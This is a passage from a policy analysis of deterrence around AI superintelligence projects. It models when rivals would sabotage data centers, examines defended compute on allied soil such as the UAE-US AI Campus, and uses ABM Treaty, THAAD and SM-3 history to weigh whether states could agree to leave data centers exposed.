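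Frelinger and Mueller's other recommendation, to develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, addresses that fear more directly. A country that could keep its submarines hidden, its power on and its networks secure could tolerate a rival's success. In the model, protecting data centers lowers q, while protecting submarines and power grids lowers L, the loss a country expects from its rival's success. Let q be 0.5 and the cost of attacking 20. A country that expects to lose 100 will attack, because an attack saves it 50 on average. If its own preparations reduce the expected loss to 30, an attack saves only 15 and isn't worthwhile, even though the data center is no better protected.

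The case for resilience in general is therefore stronger than the case for protecting compute. It also requires each side to accept the other's preparations, because Mazarr's aim of mutual confidence depends on both countries becoming hard to dominate. The United States can make itself less afraid of Chinese AI, but only China can take most of the steps that would reduce its own fear of American AI.

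Protection also gives more time to its owner than to the rival. If an American training run fails mysteriously, a company with clean copies and spare chips can resume work while investigators look for the cause, and the president does not have to retaliate on a guess. The spare chips give China no extra time, so if it thinks the American project will finish in two months, it still has only two months to decide what to do.

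Nor does protection remove the pressure to hurry the research. In Tan's model of a race without sabotage, both countries still rushed to deploy.

### Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

How much a rival expects to lose depends largely on whether it thinks the first superintelligence will bring lasting dominance. Suppose a project is already under way. Its rival would lose 100 if success brought lasting dominance but only 10 if the advantage was temporary, and it would lose 20 by attacking.

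| Chance that an attack stops the project (q) | Rival attacks if it thinks the chance of lasting dominance is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.1 | Never attacks |

A rival may attack a weakly protected data center even if it thinks lasting dominance is quite unlikely. If the protection is very strong, even a rival that is certain of being dominated has no reason to attack the site. But that rival holds back because an attack seems hopeless, not because it feels safe, and it would probably look for something else to threaten. Between these extremes, the decision to attack depends on both the strength of the protection and how likely the rival thinks dominance is.

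In RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, according to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

Supporters of resilience mostly doubt that being first would be decisive. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and thinks subjects such as biology and strategy are too complicated for more intelligence to yield steady gains. Even a brilliant discovery has to pass testing, and a factory has to make the product. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

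*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related argument about accidents. The country that leads in AI may also suffer the most disruption from it, so a more careful country could overtake it. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI but loses 60 to accidents, while a follower that starts a year later gains 80 and loses 20. At the end of the leader's third year, both have a net gain of 120, and from then on the follower is ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that an early economic lead must last, but it is less reassuring to a government that expects the leader to use a decisive weapon in the first year.

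Wildeford and Delaney give different reasons. In April 2025 they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. They also expected nuclear weapons to remain a deterrent. A reader replied in the comments that a six-month lead could become a large gap in ability if progress sped up. If research went ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace. China could not rely on theft to close that gap if the developer had greatly improved its security, as supporters of hardening recommend.

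This is why Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize an intelligence recursion so heavily. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage." They do not think a government can base its security on the hope that the leading companies are wrong. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which makes it less safe to assume that improvement will be slow. A doubling is still far below the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration.

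The national security law publication Lawfare argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. It cites the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner, who believes that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. James Fearon disagrees in the Perry World House and RAND collection, arguing that an attacker could never test such an operation under real conditions and that missing one submarine could mean losing several cities. The defender could also deploy decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. The Modern War Institute article adds that AI would help hide weapons as well as find them, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate submarines.

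A slower threat to nuclear deterrence, a buildup of missile defenses, may be harder to dismiss. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* revisits McNamara's 1960s cost comparison. A country with a large lead in AI might automate most weapons development and make stopping a missile cheaper than adding one. If its interceptors cost $500,000 each, it could outbuild a rival whose missiles still cost $1 million, without attempting the untested disarming strike that Fearon considers implausible. Fearon himself allows that AGI could advance missile defense and set off more nuclear arms racing. A buildup on this scale would take time and be hard to hide, so the rival would have some chance to respond, unless its own AI was too far behind to help.

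On the whole, the arguments against a sudden and total victory are stronger than those against a lead that keeps growing. Resilience would help most if a lead grew slowly enough for other countries to adapt.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts, and he advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He acknowledges that this is difficult because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change. Foreign governments would probably pay more attention to American spending than to modest official statements, since Mueller's rule of thumb is that others believe a government's actions when they conflict with its words.

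### Panic in a hardened race

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an opaque and heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation." If states could neither see into a rival's project nor disrupt it, they might act early and on poor information. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that RAND's warnings about error apply to any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections would make such errors less likely.

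Governments could misjudge each other without any doctrine of sabotage, but a government that already treats sabotage as a normal response is more likely to act on a mistake.

Their warning about panic is about hardening combined with secrecy, and a state can have one without much of the other. The warning applies most directly to Wildeford and Delaney's alternative, in which the United States deliberately conceals its progress. It applies less to Mazarr's proposal, which calls for openness about American intentions, though his plan to hide parts of the AI infrastructure would cause some of the same problems. A government could try to disclose what it was developing while hiding the location of its backup sites, but inspectors could not confirm that a secret site was idle without learning where it was.

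Uncertainty can discourage an attack. The Modern War Institute article notes that doubts about the nuclear balance could lead to arms racing and aggressive spying, but could also make a first strike less tempting. A government that doesn't know where its rival's main research is happening can't count on destroying it. Hiding the project's progress may have the opposite effect, because a frightened government could imagine that the project is nearly finished.

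Mueller argues that most measures to protect AI provide little offensive power and so need not make a rival insecure. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that Beijing might see the same measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller's point holds for a fence or a backup generator on its own, but a rival will also consider what it protects. Mueller himself acknowledges that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

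Better evidence could settle some of the dispute between the two camps. They disagree about how fast automated research would go, how early a foreign intelligence service would notice it, and how much damage a developer could absorb. They also disagree about what Chinese and American leaders believe, which neither camp can observe directly.

Even if both camps accepted the same forecasts, they would still disagree about whether threatening to attack another country's laboratories is coercion. The RAND researchers think it is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression," because the country pursuing total dominance is the one coercing everybody else. Whether their answer is fair depends partly on the builder's intentions, which a saboteur may not know. It also depends on whether any country, even a well-meaning one, has the right to build something that would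 leave the rest of the world at its mercy.

People can also disagree about whether the present balance of power is worth preserving. Wildeford and Delaney observe that accepting MAIM could mean giving up a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. Some Americans might accept a higher risk of war to keep that chance, but few Chinese officials would welcome that choice.

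The camps also differ in how they treat the danger that a developer loses control of its AI. Frelinger and Mueller do not try to restrict the pace of progress, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing. Protecting data centers would leave outsiders fewer ways to stop a project that was going wrong, but someone who thinks a great-power war is the more likely catastrophe might accept that drawback.

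## Defending compute on allied soil

Governments expect one another to defend data centers on their own territory. The defense of allied compute, meaning AI data centers in a state that a stronger patron is committed to protect, is harder to judge. The patron's companies may own the chips while the ally owns the land. An attack would involve at least three governments, and the patron's promise to defend the site may be less believable than a promise to defend its own territory.

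Companies have ordinary reasons to build data centers abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that connecting a site to the power grid can take years in parts of the United States, and that some states are considering moratoriums on new data centers. Gulf countries offer cheap energy, quick approval and money from sovereign wealth funds. Brookings argues that the United States should decide which kinds of AI work can go in which countries and on what conditions. The kind of work a site does also largely determines whether defending it would weaken MAIM.

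### What the site does

Suppose the United States helps defend a data center in an allied country, and China is the rival that might want to sabotage it.

If the site hosts part of America's frontier training or research, defending it would lower q, the chance that sabotage stops the American project, just as defending a site in Texas would. Brookings includes in this category both training new models and running experiments on existing ones, and an intelligence recursion would need a great deal of computing for both.

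Some sites only run finished models for banks, offices and the public, and companies like to put them near customers so that answers arrive sooner. Destroying one would leave the frontier project intact, so defending it does little to hinder a saboteur. But research can move to chips that had been serving customers, so China might treat a large enough site as a spare research site even while it was only serving users.

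The ally might also use the site for its own bid for superintelligence. A small state that tried this alone would have to fear sabotage from every great power, and its own defenses might not last long. With American interceptors and a promise of retaliation, it could go ahead with much less fear. The United States might regret this, since it could lose as much as anyone if the ally succeeded or had an accident.

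A gentler way for the patron to stop such a project is to refuse to supply more chips. China could ask Washington to do that before considering missiles. This leverage shrinks as the ally accumulates chips, and the United States has already loosened its chip controls for one ally. Under a rule issued in July 2026, companies in the United Arab Emirates may no longer need individual licenses to buy American AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026).

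Defending allied compute threatens MAIM mainly when the site hosts the patron's frontier work or the ally's own project. If the site really only serves customers, the defenses mostly protect those customers.

### How extra sites change the odds

An allied site can also make a project harder to stop by adding to the number of sites a rival must attack. Suppose an American developer has two large data centers at home and one in an allied country, and an attack on any one of them has a 90% chance of stopping the work there. If each site could finish the project alone, a rival has to stop all three. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, assuming the attacks succeed or fail independently.

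The result is very different if the developer can't finish with only one site.

| What the project needs | Chance that attacking all three sites stops it | The same, if defenses cut the chance at the allied site to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one site | 73% | 41% |
| Any two sites | 97% | 90% |
| All three sites | 99.9% | 99.5% |

If the project needs all three sites, building one abroad gives the rival another place to break it, and interceptors around the allied site barely help. They help much more if any one site is enough. In that case, leaving all three sites undefended puts q at 0.73, above the 0.6 threshold at which the builder held back in the earlier model, so the builder is still deterred. Defending the allied site lowers q to 0.41, and the builder then goes ahead and the rival attacks.

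Assuming that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently favors the developer. If there is a 50% chance that they all succeed or fail together, for example because the sites share software, the chance that they succeed at every site rises from 73% to about 81%.

The calculation also assumes that the rival is willing to bomb all three sites. A rival that would bomb the allied site but not American soil has to rely on hackers and insiders to stop the two American sites. If they have a 40% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all three sites falls to about 14% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9).

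### Whether an ally is a safer target

A rival might prefer to strike an ally because the patron has less reason to risk a nuclear war over someone else's territory, and because the strike would probably kill fewer of the patron's citizens. President Charles de Gaulle of France questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and an ally might also doubt that its patron would take such a risk over a data center. According to the Modern War Institute article, data centers in Taiwan and Malaysia would matter in a regional conflict with China.

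But an attack on an ally can bring another country into the war. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026) reports that after Iran attacked its neighbors, Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly struck Iran themselves. The UAE also let Israeli soldiers operate an Iron Dome air defense battery on its territory for the first time. The United States could also respond to an attack on a data center in the Gulf more strongly than the site itself seemed to justify, because ignoring the attack might make Japan and South Korea doubt that it would defend them.

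Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and the project depends on a single allied site. If the rival strikes the site, it would lose 20 if the patron stays out and 95 if the patron retaliates as it would for an attack on its own soil.

| Chance that the strike stops the project | Rival strikes if it thinks the chance of full retaliation is below |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 93% |
| 70% | 67% |
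| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | Never strikes |

If the site is undefended, the patron's promise to retaliate has to be almost completely believable to prevent an attack. If defenses cut an attack's chance of success to 50%, a 40% chance of full retaliation is enough. Interceptors can therefore make up for a doubtful promise. They may also make the promise more believable if the patron's own soldiers operate them, because an attack on the site might kill those soldiers.

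A rival gains much less from striking an allied site if the developer could finish the project at home, because the strike would remove some computing and start a fight without stopping the project. An allied site is most tempting as a target when the ally's patron depends on it. Brookings worries that such dependence could draw the United States into new defense commitments if training clusters that are slow to replace become concentrated abroad, somewhat as its reliance on Taiwanese chip factories has given it a larger stake in Taiwan.

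A rival can also pressure the host government without attacking. According to the Modern War Institute article, it is hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but China might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to data centers there. China could not do this to data centers in Texas. Fear of attack can also influence the host's decisions. Before the 2026 war, some Gulf states reportedly refused to let the United States use their airspace for attacks on Iran, presumably because they feared retaliation. An ally within range of the rival's missiles might similarly ask an American company not to run its most alarming research there.

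### Article IX of the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in 1972. In Article IX of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each promised "not to deploy outside its national territory" the missile defenses the treaty limited, and not to transfer them to other states. An agreed statement extended the transfer ban to blueprints made specifically for building such systems.

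Without Article IX, the limits on home territory would have been easy to evade. The United States could have kept to one site in North Dakota while placing radars and interceptors in allied countries closer to Soviet missile fields. A radar near the Soviet Union could have detected missiles sooner after launch, giving interceptors elsewhere more time to reach them. The Soviet Union complained in the 1980s when the United States began replacing old early-warning radars in Greenland and England with much more capable ones. American officials answered that the radars had been there before the treaty and that the treaty allowed modernization.

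Article IX covered only defenses against long-range strategic missiles. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* notes that the two countries remained free to develop defenses against shorter-range ones, so the United States could send Patriot batteries to its allies. As interceptors improved, the two kinds of defense became harder to distinguish. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to distinguish them partly by the speed of the interceptor and of the targets used in tests, but the agreements never took effect. Article IX lapsed when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

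If a promise not to fortify data centers applied only at home, a state could leave its domestic sites exposed and move its most important research to a protected campus in a friendly country. Even the ABM Treaty would have allowed an ordinary air defense battery in an allied country if it could stop only shorter-range missiles, and such a battery might be all that a data center in the Gulf needs.

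### THAAD in South Korea

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016 and a series of missiles afterward. That July, the United States and South Korea announced they would place an American missile defense battery in South Korea. The system, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), intercepts short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles as they descend, up to about 200 kilometers away.

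China objected mainly to the radar, which can either guide THAAD's interceptors or run in a longer-range mode that tracks missiles soon after launch. Chinese officials feared that it could track missiles rising from northeastern China and help American interceptors in Alaska tell warheads from decoys. That would have made a small Chinese nuclear force less certain to get through. They also saw the battery as a step toward bringing South Korea into an American and Japanese missile defense network.

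American and South Korean officials replied that the THAAD battery was meant only to defend against North Korea. They said they would run its radar in the shorter-range mode and pointed out that its interceptors could not reach Chinese missiles on their way to the United States. China did not accept their offer of technical briefings. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan, which probably made the one in South Korea less valuable for watching China. But operators can change the radar's mode, and China had no way to check which one they were using.

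China punished the host country by stopping group tours to South Korea and restricting South Korean entertainment. After the Lotte company gave up a golf course for the battery, Chinese authorities closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. The battery began operating in May 2017 anyway. That October the two governments agreed to repair relations, and South Korea's foreign minister said the country was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network and would not form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. China came to treat these statements as commitments, but a later South Korean government said they were not.

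Economic pressure did not remove the battery, but it seems to have discouraged South Korea from accepting more. A rival government that opposed a data center abroad could try the same thing. The host would have to weigh the site against its trade with the rival, and if it gave in, the rival would have stopped the work there at much less risk than by bombing it. South Korea had a strong reason to resist, since North Korean missiles threatened its own people. A host whose data center mostly served an American company's research might give in sooner.

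### Interceptors in Romania and Poland

Russia's dispute with the United States over missile defense in Europe has lasted longer. In 2007 the George W. Bush administration proposed putting ten large interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop long-range missiles that Iran might build. Article IX of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have banned them, but the United States had withdrawn from the treaty in 2002. President Obama replaced the plan in 2009 with smaller SM-3 interceptors on ships and at one land site each in Romania and Poland. The Romanian site opened in May 2016. NATO declared the Polish one ready in July 2024, about six years late.

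Russia feared that later versions of these interceptors would be able to stop its intercontinental missiles. It also objected to the launchers, which are derived from a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. It believed a seemingly defensive site could be turned into a base for attacking Russia with little warning. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned land-based launchers for such weapons.

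American officials answered that the sites were meant to defend against Iran. There were only a few dozen interceptors, and they were too slow and badly placed to catch Russian missiles flying over the Arctic toward the United States. The officials also said the launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In 2013 the United States canceled the planned final version of the interceptor, which was designed to stop intercontinental missiles, but Russia kept objecting.

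Some later American tests made Russia's fears look less far-fetched. In August 2019, just after leaving the 1987 treaty over a Russian missile it called a violation, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Europe. The Pentagon said the launcher was configured differently. In November 2020 an SM-3 fired from a ship destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. This showed that Russia had reason to think about later versions of the interceptors as well as those first installed, though one success against a simple target is far from a defense against Russia's arsenal.

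In response, President Putin warned in 2016 that Romania would be in Russia's crosshairs. Russia also placed nuclear-capable Iskander missiles in its Kaliningrad region, beside Poland, and in 2024 it called the Polish site a priority target. It has not attacked either site. In early 2022 the United States offered to let Russia confirm that neither site held Tomahawk missiles, in exchange for similar access to two Russian bases, but the two countries reached no agreement before Russia invaded Ukraine.

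In both disputes the defender said, probably truthfully, that the threat was a third country. The rival judged the equipment by what it could do, or might do after an upgrade. The hosts became targets for sanctions or missiles, but all the sites survived and the rival never used force against them. This is some evidence that a great power will complain about a defended site on allied soil without attacking it.

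The disputes over THAAD and the SM-3 are an imperfect guide to data centers. Those interceptors worried China and Russia because they might weaken nuclear retaliation. Interceptors in Abu Dhabi wouldn't stop Chinese missiles aimed at the United States, so China would have reason to object only if it feared what the data center was being used for. If it did, it might also face a deadline for acting, which neither China nor Russia faced in the earlier disputes.

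### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE–US AI Campus is the most prominent current example of allied compute. Emirati and American leaders announced it during President Trump's visit in May 2025 as a 26-square-kilometer campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Its first large part is Stargate UAE. The work is led by G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

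Gulf states may have made their data centers more attractive targets by siding with American technology. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran attacked the data centers for this reason and because the United States was using commercial computing for military operations. G42, an Emirati AI company, was one of only two non-American companies on a list of Iran's targets.

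Iran's threat to the campus itself was different. In April an Iranian general published a video with satellite images of the site, but Small Wars Journal reports that he threatened to attack it only if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was treating the campus as a hostage, much as the superpowers treated each other's cities. Defending the campus would weaken that threat, but Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

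*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from September, cites six people familiar with the plans. They expect the first phase to continue at the original site, with some added protection from aerial attack, and the rest of the project to become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Some buildings may go underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', might be stored inside mountains in the north and northeast. G42 says the work is proceeding as planned, and Reuters could not determine how close the government is to a final design.

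By December the builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and were starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate.

OpenAI, the main expected tenant, has been more hesitant. In September it paused its plans to lease the data center because of the damage to similar sites, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It had still not signed a lease at the end of that month, the Congressional Research Service reports. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on the infrastructure.

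It is therefore unclear what the campus will be used for. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was to oversee both training models and running finished ones there, which would make the campus part of an American frontier project. But Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, which is also a partner, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the best models, which sounds more like serving users.

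The UAE also develops its own models, though it does not look close to the frontier. Users of Jais, one of those models, told DW (2026) that its results were "surprisingly poor", and independent researchers said claims for a later one, K2 Think, were exaggerated. Saudi Arabia seems to be moving further from frontier work. Its officials were emphasizing applications over training new models even before the war, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

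According to the Modern War Institute article, one training run could soon need up to a gigawatt. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would fall well short of that, so in late 2026 an American company probably couldn't finish a superintelligence project at that campus alone. If completed, the campus could supply a full gigawatt.

How the UAE divides the rest of its planned capacity would then affect how hard a project is to sabotage. If it built five one-gigawatt sites, each might be able to continue a project alone, so a saboteur would have to stop all five. Twenty-five 200-megawatt sites would be harder to destroy completely, but none could do a gigawatt training run alone. They might still suit research by many AI systems working separately.

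Burying data centers in the mountains would mainly protect military data, at least as Reuters describes the plans. It would do little to protect a frontier project in the buildings outside Abu Dhabi.

### What the United States has promised

The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the UAE. A defense cooperation agreement between the two countries has been in force since 2019, but the Congressional Research Service says it "is not a mutual defense treaty." In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited the UAE and reaffirmed the American commitment to its security. Washington does not seem to have publicly promised to defend the AI campus specifically.

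Between the start of the war and the end of September, the administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth about $8.6 billion, including a $4.5 billion long-range radar that works with THAAD and a $2.1 billion system for stopping small drones at fixed sites. The United States and the UAE are also setting up a joint military AI unit in Abu Dhabi with about 20 specialists. *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit focused on intelligence* (Ata, 2026) lists infrastructure security among the unit's aims.

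Qatar has a stronger formal promise. In a fall 2025 executive order, Trump declared that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to U.S. peace and security, as JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar* reports. A large data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. But the order is less binding than a Senate-approved treaty, according to Axios' *Trump gives Qatar unprecedented security guarantee after Israeli attack* (2025), and a later president could revoke it.

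The promise did not keep Qatar's infrastructure safe. In March 2026 an Iranian attack on the Ras Laffan gas complex cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas by an estimated 17%, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is limited evidence against such promises, because the United States was already bombing Iran and the threat of war could no longer deter it much. A promise to protect a data center might work better in peacetime, when a rival could still avoid war by not attacking.

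There is some evidence that the United States will retaliate for attacks on its allies' data centers. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, describes an American strike on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's attacks on its neighbors' data centers. But the strike came during a wider war, so it is hard to know whether the Iranian data center would have survived if Iran had not attacked those sites.

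A formal American guarantee for the campus would reassure investors and might make Iran more cautious in a future crisis. It would also give China reason to think that sabotaging research there could mean war with the United States. If the campus serves Emirati offices, that would barely weaken MAIM. If an American developer later moves frontier work there, the guarantee would protect that work too, even if no one announced a change of policy.

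### Reading a regional air defense

Even without such a guarantee, the campus will benefit from defenses meant to protect other places. Reuters' sources place it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. A long-range battery that protects the base would help protect the campus too. A THAAD battery near Abu Dhabi might also cover the city and perhaps Dubai, about 130 kilometers away.

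The wider network protects even more. The Congressional Research Service cites US Central Command as saying that American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles aimed at American forces, Israel and Arab states. An analyst in Beijing could not reasonably conclude that this network's purpose was to shelter a superintelligence project. The UAE would have wanted nearly all of its share of these defenses even if it had never bought an AI chip.

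A defense network bought to stop Iran would also make a small Chinese strike on Abu Dhabi less likely to succeed. The city is roughly 2,600 kilometers from China's western edge, within range of Chinese intermediate-range missiles, which are among the types THAAD can intercept. A large strike could probably still overwhelm the network, but it would be more likely than a small one to start a war.

China would probably consider quieter methods first. Brookings warns that foreign sites are exposed to theft, insiders and covert access, and that the host's laws may let its government demand data or changes to how the site operates. If these weaknesses are worse in the Gulf than in the United States, moving frontier research to the Gulf could make it easier to sabotage, even as the air defenses improved. A developer worried about China might do better to keep the research at home.

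Short-range defenses are easier to interpret than a regional network because guns, jammers and small interceptors can protect only what is close to them. If the UAE puts them around one data center and leaves similar buildings without any, it probably values that one more, though after the attacks on Amazon the reason could still be commercial. A rival would learn more from seeing an American developer fill the campus with its newest training hardware than from seeing another Patriot battery arrive at Al Dhafra.

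## Whether rivals could agree to leave data centers exposed

If a government can't tell why its rival has installed a missile battery, the two could try to agree in advance which defenses each will do without, as Hendrycks and colleagues want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. A workable agreement would have to cover much more.

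### What a limit would have to define

Negotiators would need to decide which data centers must stay exposed. The rule can't cover only those that host superintelligence research, because an owner can change what a building is used for. Size is easier to check, so the rule might instead cover every data center that draws more than 100 megawatts. But a builder could then dig ten caverns of 90 megawatts each, link them by cable, and have 900 megawatts underground without breaking the rule. The agreement would therefore also need to cap each party's total underground capacity.

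The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods halve every year the computing a project needs, one that needs a gigawatt today will need about 60 megawatts in four years. The rule would also have to apply in allied countries, as Article IX of the ABM Treaty did. Otherwise each side could move its most important work abroad.

The negotiators would then have to sort defenses into permitted and forbidden ones. One version might look like this.

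| Defense | Ordinary reason to want it | How a rival could check | Plausible rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fences, guards, strong doors | Criminals and terrorists | Visits | Allow |
| Guns and jammers against drones | Terrorists and weaker states | Satellite images, visits | Allow, with a cap |
| Layered missile defense | Attack by a hostile state | Satellite images of radars and launchers | Ban or cap near large sites |
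| Deep burial | Wartime protection, military secrets | Satellite images of digging | Ban above a set size |
| Concealment | Military secrecy | Spies, suppliers' records, inspections | Ban, and make states declare their sites |
| Strong cyber security | Theft of models and data | Deep access to the network | Leave out |
| Work spread over many sites | Reliability, faster service | Deep access to the network | Leave out |

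Cyber security and dispersal are among the cheapest and quickest ways to protect a project, and an agreement would probably have to allow both. It would then preserve the option of bombing a data center while hacking one became steadily harder. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want hacking to work well enough that nobody needs to use missiles.

Permitted air defenses would be hard to distinguish from forbidden ones, because the guns and small missiles that stop Iranian drones can also stop some of the cruise missiles a great power might fire at the same data center.

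### The 1997 line between theater and strategic defense

American and Russian negotiators spent about four years on a similar problem in the 1990s. The ABM Treaty placed few limits on theater defenses, which stop shorter-range missiles, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop long-range strategic missiles, a term it did not define.

The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains how that omission became a problem. In 1972 the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic. By the 1990s some theater missiles flew farther, including a Chinese one with a range of 3,500 kilometers. Iraq had also fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, and American Patriot batteries had performed poorly against them. The United States wanted better theater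 defenses that the treaty would not cover.

Washington proposed that the treaty cover an interceptor only if it had shown in tests that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. This threshold was convenient because the Chinese missile reportedly peaked at about 5 kilometers per second and modern strategic missiles at 7 or more.

Russia worried about what American interceptors might be able to do, whether or not they had been tested doing it. It wanted the treaty to cover any interceptor that flew faster than 3 kilometers per second, and to limit the number, location and radar power of theater defenses. The US Army's THAAD interceptor reportedly reached about 2.8 kilometers per second, so it would have been under the speed threshold, but two designs that the US Navy was considering flew at 4 or more and would have been covered.

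In September 1997, the two countries signed agreements with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine that used both numbers. A theater system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometers per second would automatically comply if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometers per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometers. Systems with faster interceptors had to meet the same test limits, but meeting them did not guarantee compliance, and each country would judge for itself whether its system complied. The agreements also banned space-based interceptors for theater defense.

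Russia got a statement of principles rather than binding limits on the number and location of U.S. theater defenses. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), theater defenses were not to "pose a realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, and their scale was to match the missile threats their owner faced. The countries also promised to exchange data on their systems every year and to announce certain tests in advance.

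American officials said that the text's duty to consult gave Russia no veto over new systems, but some Russian observers thought both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy one. Critics in Congress feared that the United States would hold back its own programs to avoid such arguments. They also disliked a companion agreement on which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* points out that this agreement bound only four of the fifteen former Soviet states and left the other eleven free to build missile defenses. Russia approved the 1997 package in 2000, but the US Senate never did. According to the Arms Control Association, efforts to bring it into force ended after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

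The 1997 line had two advantages that a limit on defending data centers would lack. First, theater and strategic missiles differed clearly in speed, whereas the weapons a great power might use against a data center overlap with those Iran has used. Second, the line depended largely on tests, which other countries can watch. Watching tests would be less useful for checking a limit on defending data centers, because an owner can test an interceptor at a distant range and then place it beside a data center.

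The principle that defenses should match the threat looks more useful. It would allow more protection in Abu Dhabi than in Nevada. But each government judges for itself what threats it faces. The United States could truthfully say that Nevada is within reach of North Korean missiles, and China would have little basis to object.

The talks also took discouragingly long. The two governments needed about four years, even though they already had a treaty, a standing commission to discuss it and two decades of practice. Negotiators starting now on data centers might finish after advances in the technology had made their thresholds useless.

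### What a rival could check

Burying a data center is the easiest violation to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey from MIRI, rates satellite imagery as highly feasible within a year for spotting the construction of data centers, chip factories and power supplies. Infrared images can help show which data centers are running, because constant computing and cooling may keep a data center at nearly the same temperature all day. Governments already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction.

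Analysts using satellite images probably can't tell an AI data center from an ordinary one, and may mistake either for another industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that an underwater or carefully hidden data center would be hard to find. It suggests checking suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Inspectors could also compare a building with its declared design, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to check for hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

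A rival also has time to react to burial, because digging a large cavern takes years. It would have much less time to react to interceptors, because many air defense batteries travel on trucks. An owner could obey a cap for a decade and then surround its data centers with batteries within days. The ABM Treaty addressed this danger by banning mobile systems and restricting large radars. Armies need mobile air defenses for other purposes, so a ban on them is unrealistic, and a cap on interceptors near data centers would be weakest in a crisis.

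A limit on cyber security would be nearly impossible to verify. An inspector who learned enough to confirm that a network was weak would also learn how to break into it, and the owner could fix the weakness as soon as the inspector left.

### Seeing the building but not the project

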